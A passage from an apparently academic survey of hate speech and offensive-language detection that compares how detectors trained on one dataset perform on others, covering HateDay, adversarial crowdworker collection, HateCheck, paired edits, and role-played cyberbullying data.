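The same formula can be used to estimate how much of the gap on HateDay could be due to the rarity of hateful tweets. If a tenth of the texts in an academic dataset are hateful, a threshold with 40 per cent precision there would have a precision of about 4 per cent on tweets that are 0.7 per cent hateful. The average on HateDay was higher, at 9.4 per cent. The estimate is rough, because average precision combines many thresholds and the academic datasets vary widely. But it means that rarity alone could account for the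 whole fall from 40 to 9.4 per cent, and we can't tell from the three averages how much is due to domain.

Researchers could easily test how much of the gap in average precision is due to the share of hateful texts. They could remove hateful texts at random from the academic datasets until 0.7 per cent of the texts were hateful, then measure average precision again. Any remaining gap would be due to differences in the text or the labels. They could also compare AUC on the two kinds of data.

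### Other causes of the low scores

Comparing two detectors on the same tweets also removes the effect of how rare hateful tweets are. On the Nigerian tweets, a detector built for Nigerian Twitter had an average precision of 30.9 per cent, while Perspective API had 8.6 per cent. Tonneau and colleagues based their annotation guidelines partly on the definition behind the Nigerian detector, so its lead may come from the shared definition as much as from handling local English better. Both scores are uncertain because only about 60 of the 20,000 Nigerian tweets were hateful.

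Of the 50 tweets that the best detector in each language or country scored as most hateful, on average 32 per cent were merely offensive. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranges from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so a detector that confuses the two will raise many false alarms. A dataset with few merely offensive texts hides this weakness. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech to report or criticise it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

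Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that detectors missed in 10 of the 12 samples. Political groups were among the most common targets in HateDay, and attacks on them made up 66 per cent of hate in German, but academic datasets have mostly focused on other groups. Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the targets in each language's or country's datasets matched those in its HateDay sample. Detectors did better where the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

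This is some of the best evidence that topic matters, but it comes from only 12 samples, and the rarity of hate also affects their scores. India had both a close topic match and the highest share of hateful tweets, so part of its high score (42.9 per cent for the best detector) comes from hate being more common there.

### Using the detectors for moderation

A moderation team may care less about precision than about how much hate it can find with the staff it has. If moderators read the 1 per cent of tweets that the best detector scores highest, they find between 20 and 40 per cent of all hate in most languages and countries. If they read 10 per cent, they find between 70 and 90 per cent. Reading 10 per cent at random would find only 10 per cent of the hate, so the detectors help considerably. But to cover 10 per cent of English tweets, moderators would still have to read 5.1 million a day.

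HateDay covers one site on one day, the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, and the public detectors were those available in August 2024. But the rarity of hateful tweets limits newer detectors too. If 0.7 per cent of tweets are hateful and a detector catches 90 per cent of them, more than half of its flags will be wrong once it also flags more than about 6 in every 1,000 harmless tweets.

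## Offensive messages written by crowdworkers, tested against Wikipedia comments

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tested whether a detector trained on collected English comments also works on messages that people wrote on request. The team, mostly from Facebook, wanted to protect chatbots from users like those who provoked Microsoft's Tay into posting racist tweets in 2016. Their detectors covered all offensive language, so the scores don't measure hate speech alone.

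### Talk-page comments and two sets of written messages

The collected text came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, sampled comments from 2004 to 2015 and had at least ten crowdworkers label each one. Only 0.9 per cent of a random sample were personal attacks. To find more, they added comments by users blocked for personal attacks, five from around the time of each block, and 16.9 per cent of these were attacks. This selection favours the kinds of attack that Wikipedia's moderators punish, but it doesn't favour particular words as a keyword search does.

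Dinan and colleagues used a later version of the dataset, with about 147,000 comments labeled for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. They merged the six into one offensive class, which covers about a tenth of the comments.

They then had crowdworkers write 3,000 offensive messages under each of two instructions. For the free set, workers submitted messages that they considered offensive. For the adversarial set, workers tried to write offensive messages that a detector would classify as harmless. They could earn up to five points a game, with two attempts at each point, but the points did not affect their pay. Half the time they received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied.

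The researchers gave workers only one definition, that a message is offensive if it would be out of place in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They kept the wording loose to avoid imposing their own view of what is offensive, and it covers far more than hate speech. In a sample of 100 free messages, 60 were bullying and only 16 attacked a protected group. The paper describes no further labelling of the offensive messages after they were written, so each label rests on one worker's judgement of what is offensive.

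Finally, the researchers added 27,000 harmless messages to each set, so that a tenth of the messages in each were offensive, about the same share as in the Wikipedia data. They took these from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between pairs of crowdworkers, and had two other workers confirm that each message was harmless.

### Scores at home and elsewhere

Dinan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments alone, on the comments plus the free set, and on the comments plus the adversarial set. The table gives F1 for the offensive class on a scale of 0 to 100.

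| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Free messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia and free messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The Wikipedia detector scored 15 points lower on the free messages than on Wikipedia comments because it missed more of the offensive texts. It caught only 58 per cent of the offensive free messages, compared with 82 per cent of the offensive Wikipedia comments. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of harmless texts in both tests. The share of offensive text was also about the same in both test sets, unlike in most cross-dataset tests, so it can't explain the drop. Some of the missed messages may not have been toxic by Wikipedia's labels, since a remark can be unsuitable for a stranger without being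 toxic.

Adding the free messages to the training data raised the score on such messages to 88.0 and cost only about a point on Wikipedia. The adversarial messages seem to have helped less, with a score of 83.7 on the free set, but F1 hides a difference in caution:

| Training data | Offensive free messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 58% | 1.4% |
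| Wikipedia and free messages | 85% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 92% | 3.0% |

The detector trained on adversarial messages caught more of the offensive free messages than any other detector, but it also raised the most false alarms. False alarms also explain its lower score on Wikipedia comments, where its recall rose from 82 to 86 per cent but its precision fell from 85 to 71 per cent.

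### Why the first detector scored zero

A message entered the adversarial set only if the Wikipedia detector had classified it as harmless. That detector therefore catches none of the set's offensive messages, so its recall and F1 are both zero. A detector that caught 99 per cent of all offensive messages would also have scored zero if the researchers had used it to select the set. A program that flags every message would have an F1 of 18 on this set.

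The workers' success rate is better evidence of how easily the detector failed. In the first round of 1,000 messages, 74 per cent of submissions got past it. Dinan and colleagues then trained a new detector on those messages, and in the next round workers had to get past both the new one and the original. They repeated this once more. The success rate fell to 31 per cent in the second round and 18 per cent in the third. Hate speech researchers later extended the procedure to further rounds with trained annotators.

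The detector that scored 67.6 was trained after the third round and was not used to select the messages. The detector trained on free messages was not used to select them either, but it had been trained on the same Wikipedia comments as the detectors that were, so it probably missed some of the same kinds of offensive messages. Its F1 fell from 68.6 on first-round messages to 13.7 on third-round ones. Part of the gap between the two detectors also arises because the one that scored 67.6 had been trained on other messages from the same three rounds.

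### How the instruction changed the messages

The adversarial messages contained far less profanity than the free ones and used the word "not" more often.

| Share of offensive messages (%) | Free | Adversarial, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a word from a profanity list | 18.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| With the word "not" | 2.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.8 |

Selection explains some of this, because the detector would have removed many profane messages even if the workers had written as before. But they evidently wrote differently too, since the Wikipedia detector caught 58 per cent of the free messages in the test set and only 26 per cent of everything workers submitted in the first adversarial round.

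Annotators also compared 100 free messages with 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing which were which. Negation of any kind appeared in 12 per cent of the free messages and 23 per cent of the adversarial ones. Figurative language rose from 11 to 19 per cent, and messages that required world knowledge rose from 8 to 14 per cent. In samples this small, the last two differences could be due to chance.

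In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in a later project, where workers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the workers' messages were offensive less often and the chatbots' replies were offensive more often.

Offensive messages written by crowdworkers therefore do not form a single domain. The crowdworkers who wrote the two 2019 sets received the same definition of offensive language, yet the detector trained on free messages caught only 86 of the 300 offensive messages in the adversarial test.

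### Harmless messages from a different source

The main weakness of the written sets is that their offensive and harmless messages come from different sources. Workers wrote the offensive messages on request, while the harmless ones came from ConvAI2, where people chatted about their interests and, as Xu and colleagues note, were told not to use toxic language. A detector could learn to recognise ConvAI2's small talk and flag everything else. The usual test could not reveal this dataset artifact, because its harmless messages also come from ConvAI2. APEACH reduces this risk by having its paid workers write non-hateful sentences on the same topics as the hateful ones.

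The published scores give some idea of how far the detectors relied on this shortcut. The Wikipedia detector had never trained on ConvAI2, so it could not have learned the shortcut. The detector trained on free messages could have, and its 20-point advantage on the free set may be partly due to it. But if it had simply flagged everything unlike ConvAI2, it should have caught nearly all the offensive messages from the first adversarial round, and it caught 58 of 100. It had therefore learned more than the source. (Later rounds are less informative, because workers then had to get past detectors that had also trained on ConvAI2, and messages resembling small talk may have been more likely to succeed.)

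A direct test would have the same workers write harmless messages and count how many the detector flags. If it flagged many more of those messages than of ConvAI2's, much of the 88.0 would be due to the source of the messages.

The harmless class can also mislead a detector when both classes come from one site. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted the Wikipedia comments by topic and found that 54 per cent were about topics such as editing, deletion and copyright. These topics made up 58 per cent of the harmless comments but only 18 per cent of the toxic ones. Removing comments on these topics from the training data did not make the detector worse on Wikipedia, and made it slightly better on tweets, where it caught more abuse and raised fewer false alarms.

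Newer systems have the same problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied detectors of malicious requests to language models. The detectors were trained on 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only harmless requests. Standard tests gave an AUC 8 to 16 points higher than tests on datasets left out of training entirely. There was also a large gap in accuracy on datasets that contained both classes, so including both in every dataset would not fully solve the problem.

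### What later conversational datasets kept and changed

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Xu and colleagues at the same laboratory scored 90.7 on the free messages and 80.4 on the adversarial ones with a detector pretrained on Reddit discussions. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 95 and 91 from tuning PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples from each set. Both groups trained on the same sets that supplied the test messages, so their scores do not measure transfer and may be inflated by the source shortcut.

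PaLM also scored 89 on the free messages, with no tuning and at most 12 examples in its prompt. A model can learn little about what ConvAI2 looks like from so few examples, so a capable model can apparently do well on the free messages mostly by recognising offensive language.

Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 adversarial replies to excerpts from ConvAI2 conversations. A harmless-looking reply can be cruel in context, such as an encouraging answer to a question about self-harm. Giving BERT the preceding conversation raised its F1 on these replies from 59.0 to 66.4.

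Xu and colleagues kept the adversarial instruction but had workers talk to chatbots, so the harmless text came from the same conversations as the offensive text. Three other people checked the labels. A detector trained on the Wikipedia comments and both 2019 written sets scored 61.0 on these conversations. One that was also trained on the new data scored 80.8, but it was a larger model and received the preceding turns as input.

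Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) went back mainly to collected text. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, they gathered replies from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots, and kept only those that seemed harmless on their own. Each of their five categories, such as biased opinions, has both safe and unsafe replies. The 2019 detector had a macro F1 of 59.3 on these replies, not far above the 50.8 of random guessing. A detector trained on the new replies reached 85.7. Part of the difference is due to definitions, because the new dataset also counts unqualified medical advice as unsafe.

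For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 requests that real users had sent to the chatbot Vicuna. A detector trained on older comments released by Jigsaw had an F1 of 28.4 on these requests. One trained on abuse in earlier conversations with chatbots scored 51.6, and one trained on other requests to Vicuna scored 72.1. Detectors trained on collected text evidently also transfer poorly when the new text has a different purpose, such as giving instructions instead of commenting.

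In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 datasets for language model safety. They found that about half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who built them, and that very few contained natural conversations with users.

The 2019 messages are also still in use. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, machine-translated the replies written for ConvAI2 conversations from English into seven other languages and gave them to competitors as training data for safety detectors. The harmless examples still came from ConvAI2, so the translated versions have the same weakness as the original.

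## Four rounds of hate speech written by trained annotators

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) adapted the adversarial rounds of Dinan and colleagues to collect hate speech. They hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers. In about four months, the annotators wrote 41,255 English entries, 54 per cent of them hateful. The same annotators wrote the harmless entries, so a detector can't separate the two classes by their source, which it could do in the 2019 datasets.

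The researchers knew who the annotators were. Nine in ten had a degree, and more than half had been targets of online abuse. They attended training sessions and daily meetings. They earned £16 an hour, so unlike APEACH's workers, they did not earn more by writing short, obvious sentences.

They used an identity-based definition of hate speech, under which attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals did not count.

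### What changed in each round

The researchers trained the first detector on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets of hate speech and toxicity, including the tweet datasets of Davidson and colleagues and of Founta and colleagues. The detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. An annotator typed in an entry and immediately saw how the detector classified it. After each round, the researchers added the new entries to the training data and trained another detector for the annotators to fool.

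| Round | Entries | Instructions | Fooled the detector | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | Invent anything that fools the detector | 54.7% | – |
| 2 | 9,996 | Use a list of 22 likely weaknesses | 34.3% | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | Model entries on real hateful posts | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | As in round 3, with one target group per annotator | 27.7% | 0.52 |

The weaknesses in round two came from earlier research. For hateful entries, they included rhetorical questions, words with spaces between the letters, and hostile sentences built around the word "love". For harmless entries, they included swearing, insults aimed at objects, and hate speech quoted to condemn it.

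In rounds three and four, the annotators looked for material on real hate sites but had to change it substantially before entering it. These rounds therefore contain imitations of real posts rather than samples.

Entries stayed in the dataset whether or not they fooled the detector. This avoids the problem with Dinan and colleagues' adversarial set, on which the original detector was bound to score zero. The annotators' falling success rate probably understates how much the detectors improved, because the annotators also got better at fooling them.

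### Paired edits

From round two onwards, half of the entries were paired edits. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to give it the opposite label. "Typical Northporters, can't even park a car" could become harmless in several ways:

- changing the target: "Typical learner drivers, can't even park a car."
- reversing the sentiment: "Typical Northporters, can always park a car."
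- quoting the remark to reject it: "'Typical Northporters, can't even park a car' is a stupid thing to say."

In the last two pairs, "Northporters" appears in both the hateful entry and the harmless one, so it does not predict the label. To classify both entries correctly, a detector has to use the part that changed. The first pair is less helpful because the group's name is what distinguishes the hateful entry. A detector trained on many such pairs could learn that naming a group is a sign of hate.

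Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, applied paired edits to existing text. They gathered sexist tweets, including some from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism. They paid crowdworkers 20 cents for each edit that removed the sexism with minimal changes. In one example, a claim that women are usually not as smart as men becomes harmless when "tall" replaces "smart". The workers produced about 2,200 edits, and the researchers discarded the 2.3 per cent that other workers still judged sexist.

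This approach combines the two ways of building a dataset. Most of the edited text keeps the topic and wording that a Twitter user chose without a prompt, but the label is fixed before the worker starts editing.

The edited tweets were much harder to classify. A simple word-based detector trained on unedited tweets had an F1 of about 90 on similar tweets, but less than 70 when edited tweets replaced the non-sexist ones in the test. A program that flagged every text containing a gendered word scored 73 on these tweets with their original labels, which makes the 90 less impressive. Adding edited tweets to the training data raised the scores on edited tweets without lowering them on unedited ones.

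The edits also weakened the "kat" artifact in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. When Samory and colleagues relabelled the tweets, many attacks on the woman from the cooking show counted as rude but not sexist, so her name became a sign of the non-sexist class instead of the sexist one. After they added edits to the training data, her name was no longer among the strongest signs of either class.

However, all the edits that Samory and colleagues used were non-sexist, so a detector could learn to treat crowdworkers' phrasing as a sign that a text is harmless. Vidgen and colleagues' pairs have less of this problem because the same annotators wrote both texts in each pair.

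### Templates and unrealistic entries

The checks in round two revealed several faults in the text. Some annotators had reused the same sentence, changing only the group, as in "Northporters are lazy" and "Southporters are lazy". They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to keep exploiting a weakness they had found. The researchers banned such sentences because they are easy for a detector to learn and so add little to the training data.

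The list of weaknesses had also led some annotators to write sentences that nobody would post. The researchers emphasized realism more in the guidelines, and in the next round had annotators work from real posts.

### Detectors that learn their writers

A less visible fault was that the detector scored substantially lower on round two when the researchers tested it on entries by annotators whose work they had kept out of the training data. It had done well when every annotator's entries appeared in both the training and the test data.

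The detector had probably learned the annotators' writing habits, a problem that also arises with the most prolific accounts in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. For example, if one annotator usually writes "honestly" in hateful entries, that word helps a detector classify that annotator's other entries but not anyone else's.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from other language tasks. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three crowd-written datasets, two of multiple-choice questions and one of sentence pairs. Including the writer's identity with each example raised BERT's accuracy by about two to four points. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their text alone. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when the test questions came from writers who were not in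 the training data.

To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of one writer's examples into the training data, keeping its total size constant. If the examples were inherently hard, this should make little difference to accuracy on that writer's remaining examples. For the most productive writers in the two question datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mainly lacked exposure to their style. Accuracy barely changed in the third dataset, which was far larger and had 380 writers.

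Vidgen and colleagues responded by taking about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training entries. The validation sets contain only entries by familiar annotators, so comparing scores on the two gives a rough idea of the effect of new annotators. A detector trained only on round two had a macro F1 of 84.4 on that round's validation set and 76.5 on its test set. If it did equally well on familiar annotators' entries in both sets, it would have scored about 69 on the new annotators' entries.

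Difficulty may explain part of this gap. The first detector was trained on none of the annotators' writing, and it also scored almost seven points lower on the test set. The published data identifies the annotator of each entry, so anyone could run Geva and colleagues' experiment on hate speech.

Using APEACH to test detectors trained on BEEP! avoids this problem, because none of APEACH's writers contributed to BEEP!. But if someone split APEACH at random into training and test sets, sentences by the same workers would appear in both.

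### How well each round prepares a detector for the others

The researchers also trained detectors on single rounds and tested them on all four. The table gives macro F1. The last row is for the detector that annotators faced in round four.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
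| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Existing datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The detector trained on round one scored 92.2 on other entries from that round but 47.7 on round three, slightly worse than random guessing. The detector trained on existing datasets, which consisted mostly of text from the web, scored 66.1 on round three. Text collected from the web seems to have prepared a detector better for realistic hate speech than invented text did.

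Training size probably isn't the explanation, even though the existing datasets contain about 50 times as many texts as round one's training data. Eight thousand written entries from round two, slightly fewer than in round one's training data, were enough to train a detector that scored 77.4 on round three.

Adversarial selection does not explain the difference either. Annotators in round three were trying to fool a detector trained on the existing datasets and both earlier rounds, so selection should have lowered the scores of detectors trained on any of these three sources. Round two had the most influence on the detector they were trying to fool, because the researchers had repeated its entries a hundred times in the training data, yet the detector trained on round two alone did best. Selection does help explain the 44.8 in the top left corner of the table, because annotators in round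 one were trying to fool the detector that received that score.

The paired edits probably matter more. They make up half of the entries in rounds two to four, and round one has none. A detector that relies on the words a pair has in common gives both versions the same label and gets one right, so it scores around 50 on pairs. Detectors trained on any of the later rounds, which all include pairs, scored between 70 and 79 on all three. Modelling entries on real posts seems to have mattered less, since the detector trained on round two did at least as well on round three as the one trained on round three.

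The choice of annotators also had a large effect. On round three's validation set, which contains only entries by familiar annotators, the detector trained on round one scored 57.8 and the one trained on existing datasets scored 58.2, whereas they were 18 points apart on the test set. On round four's validation set, the detector trained on round one was three points ahead. With about 1,000 entries in each set, chance in the choice of entries accounts for only about three points either way, so the difference between validation and test sets probably comes from who wrote the entries.

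The detector trained on round one did badly on later rounds whichever set is used, so the drop from 92.2 is good evidence of domain dependence. The comparison with existing datasets is much weaker evidence that collected text transfers better than written text, because the comparison depends on a handful of annotators.

### Less agreement on realistic text

Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.815 in round two to 0.55 in round three, when they began working from real posts. BEEP! reports a similar alpha of 0.496 for hatefulness. Implicit hostility, which people find harder to judge, rose from 15 to 24 per cent of hateful entries.

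These figures reflect more than disagreement about hatefulness, because checkers could also flag an entry as unrealistic or object to its stated target or type of hate, and the calculation treated every flag as a rejection. Still, the drop suggests that labels on text written for a dataset are clear partly because the text is artificial. When such text more closely resembles what people post, its labels become about as disputed as those on collected comments.

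### HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues tested their detectors on text from outside the project using HateCheck, a set of short constructed sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) divide these sentences into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them.

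Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators checked each of 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4 per cent of them. The researchers removed the disputed sentences and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

The table shows accuracy on five of the tests, with "Northporters" in the slot. The BERT detector was trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues.

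| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT (%) | Perspective API (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | "Northporters are scum." | Hateful | 91.4 | 98.6 |
| Added spaces | "I want to k i l l all Northporters." | Hateful | 43.9 | 74.0 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two Northporters." | Not hateful | 20.6 | 84.1 |
| Negated hate | "No Northporter deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8 | 3.8 |
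| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like 'Northporters are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 26.6 | 15.6 |

BERT had a macro F1 of 70.8 on other tweets from its own dataset, but that score does not show these weaknesses. A single overall score on HateCheck can also mislead. About 69 per cent of its sentences are hateful, so a program that flags everything gets 69 per cent right, which is more than the 63 per cent this BERT detector got.

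Vidgen and colleagues' first detector classified 60 per cent of sentences correctly, and the one trained on all the data before round four got 95 per cent right. The later detector was almost equally accurate on hateful and harmless sentences, so it was not simply flagging more sentences as hateful.

Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck can reveal particular weaknesses but can't show that a detector is good in general. They also note that the weaknesses they listed for annotators in round two are largely the same ones HateCheck tests. Apart from capitals and punctuation, 21 of their entries are identical to HateCheck sentences. That is too few to explain the improvement, but the general similarity could explain much of it. Two of the researchers had worked on both projects, and about 90 per cent of HateCheck's original sentences came from templates of the kind Vidgen and colleagues banned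 after round two.

### Paired edits tested on real tweets

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained one BERT detector on original entries from Vidgen and colleagues and another on an equal mix of originals and paired edits. They tested both detectors on HateCheck and on 1,490 real tweets from HatEval that mention identity groups.

| Test | Training data | Macro F1 | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
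|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Originals only | 67 | 35% | 24% |
| HateCheck | Half paired edits | 88 | 13% | 8% |
| Real tweets | Originals only | 60 | 44% | 36% |
| Real tweets | Half paired edits | 65 | 24% | 43% |

The paired edits raised macro F1 by 21 points on HateCheck but by only five on the tweets, where they increased false alarms. They reduced false alarms on HateCheck, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the edits had stopped the detector from flagging harmless mentions of groups.

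Sen and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to edits that change the group's name, the first kind in the Northporter example. Detectors trained only on these edits raised the most false alarms on HateCheck, and detectors trained on a mix of these and other edits raised fewer. It is therefore worthwhile to tell annotators to vary their edits, though the researchers sorted the edits by type automatically, using word lists that are only roughly accurate.

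The small gain on tweets fits HateDay, where public detectors did far better on HateCheck than on random tweets, although their scores on random tweets were also lower because hate is rare in them.

### Emoji and other languages

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the project with three rounds of entries containing emoji. It began with a detector trained on the 11 existing datasets and all four earlier rounds. The detector's F1 was 85 on the earlier rounds' test sets but only 49 on the emoji entries. Annotators in the first emoji round were trying to fool that detector, which exaggerates the gap.

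A set of constructed sentences gives a fairer comparison. The detector correctly classified 72 per cent of the hateful sentences with emoji, compared with 93 per cent of matching sentences that replaced the emoji with words or left it out. The change of style still caused many errors after four rounds of adversarial training.

One round of about 2,000 emoji entries raised F1 on emoji text from 49 to 77, and two more rounds did not raise it further. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators eventually run out of ideas and start writing simple or unrealistic text, so more rounds do not necessarily produce better data.

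*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German dataset that combines new adversarial entries with machine translations of English entries from *Learning from the Worst* and with sentences written mostly by journalists. Seven annotators with some training in computational linguistics worked on it over four months. The translations add variety with little effort, but they bring the topics and habits of a mostly British group of writers into the German data.

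For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers adapted HateCheck's English sentences to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. A detector trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets had macro F1 scores of 85, 76 and 73 on other tweets in those languages, but about 69 on the constructed sentences in each. In all three languages, it wrongly flagged more than half of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

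*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators edited machine translations of 655 templates, and local experts used national laws to help choose the target groups, which include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored highest of the 12 language models tested, with an F1 between 80 and 89 depending on the language. Sentences that condemned or negated hate were still among the hardest to classify, six years after the original HateCheck.

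Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine open models on up to 5,000 collected texts in each language, mostly from social media. F1 on the constructed sentences rose for all nine models in Vietnamese, eight in Tagalog and seven in Thai. The Tagalog training texts were tweets about elections, yet one model's F1 rose by almost 16 points, so training on collected text can improve results on constructed sentences about quite different topics.

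In Indonesian, however, six of the nine models got worse. The researchers blame the training data, because only 29 per cent of it was hateful, compared with about two-thirds of the test sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because seven models also got worse on Mandarin sentences from an earlier related test, even though half of the Mandarin training texts were hateful. Those tests include disguised spellings, such as Mandarin written in Latin letters, which may have been rare in the collected posts.

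## Role-played bullying and hate speech written by language models

Most of the datasets so far consist of single comments, sentences or messages, but bullying rarely fits in one message. *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* (Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2019) describes cyberbullying as deliberate, repeated harm by a more powerful person, so detecting it requires tracking who does what to whom. The paper compares bullying collected from a website with conversations that teenagers had acted out. Later researchers gave similar roles to language models.

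Bullies can pick on someone for any reason, so bullying only partly overlaps with hate speech. In one set of acted conversations, described below, sexist insults made up 8 per cent of the bullying labels and general insults 42 per cent.

### Why researchers can't collect private bullying

Much bullying takes place in closed chats. Six of the 26 children surveyed for *Lilo* (2026), for example, said someone had insulted them in a class WhatsApp group in the past six months. No outsider can download such a chat, and most of the people in it are minors. Researchers are left with public websites, where they can find only the bullies "rash enough to bully in the open", as Emmery and colleagues put it.

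A detector trained on toxic Wikipedia comments, written by strangers arguing about articles, did better on average across several English bullying datasets than a detector trained on any one of them. Its larger training set helps explain the result, but it could hardly have done so well unless much of the bullying in those datasets consisted of open insults.

### Teenagers in assigned roles

The acted data came from an earlier experiment with 200 adolescents aged 14 to 18, who wrote in Dutch on a closed social network. Each took over the account of a fictitious person in a group of six: a bully, a victim, two bystanders who helped the bully and two who defended the victim. They read a description of their character, then responded to opening posts that the researchers had attributed to members of the group. Some of these posts contained mild bullying and others severe bullying.

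A role constrains what people write less than APEACH's topic prompts do, because what they write depends on what the others have just written. It also doesn't determine the label of each message, because a bully can chat harmlessly and a defender can swear at the bully.

Emmery and colleagues compared three Dutch collections. The largest came from Ask.fm, where users ask each other questions, often anonymously. The smallest was messages that teenagers who had been bullied donated from Skype, Facebook and other platforms, including several pages devoted to hating one person.

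| Collection | Messages | Share that is bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm | 74,383 | 10.8% |
| Acted | 4,889 | 47.9% |
| Donated | 363 | 41.9% |

Swear words make up about 1 per cent of the words in each of the three datasets. Nearly half of the acted messages are bullying, compared with a ninth of those on Ask.fm, so the acted bullying probably contains less swearing per message than real bullying.

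### Scores in both directions

The detectors were linear models that add up a weight for each word in a text. The table gives F1 for the bullying class on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is derived from the shares above.

| Training data | Ask.fm | Acted | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm | 59.8 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| Acted | 27.3 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| Both | 60.8 | 68.1 | 51.6 |
| None (flag every message) | 19.5 | 64.8 | 59.0 |

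(In their discussion, Emmery and colleagues credit the acted data with 51.6 on Ask.fm, but in their table that is the score for the opposite direction.)

Much of the acted detector's fall from 70.8 to 27.3 could come from the rarity of bullying on Ask.fm rather than from domain dependence. A detector that caught 71 per cent of bullying and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of other messages on both datasets would have an F1 of 71 on the acted data and 36 on Ask.fm.

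The donated messages are the most interesting test because they contain real bullying from several platforms. The detector trained on acted messages scored 17 points higher on them than the Ask.fm detector, despite having a fifteenth as much training data. That is encouraging for role-play, but flagging every message would also have beaten the Ask.fm detector. A detector trained where bullying is rare tends to flag few messages, which lowers its score on a test set that is 42 per cent bullying. Training a detector on 4,889 Ask.fm messages, nearly half of them bullying, would show how much of the lead comes from the acting.

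Adding the acted data to the Ask.fm training data raised the detector's score on Ask.fm by one point, which could be chance. It raised the score on the donated messages by two points, but a detector trained only on the acted data scored 15 points higher than the combined one. The combined training data has 15 Ask.fm messages for every acted one, so the combined detector behaves much like the one trained only on Ask.fm.

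Emmery and colleagues put more weight on a test in which they merged all the messages on an Ask.fm profile into one text and counted it as positive if any message was bullying. The F1 was 26.4 for the Ask.fm detector, 50.1 for the acted one and 80.1 for the combined one. A detector trained on whole profiles scored only 50.5, so the 80.1 is hard to explain. Because long texts contain many words, small changes in a linear model's weights can reverse its classification of most such texts. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

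### A class on WhatsApp

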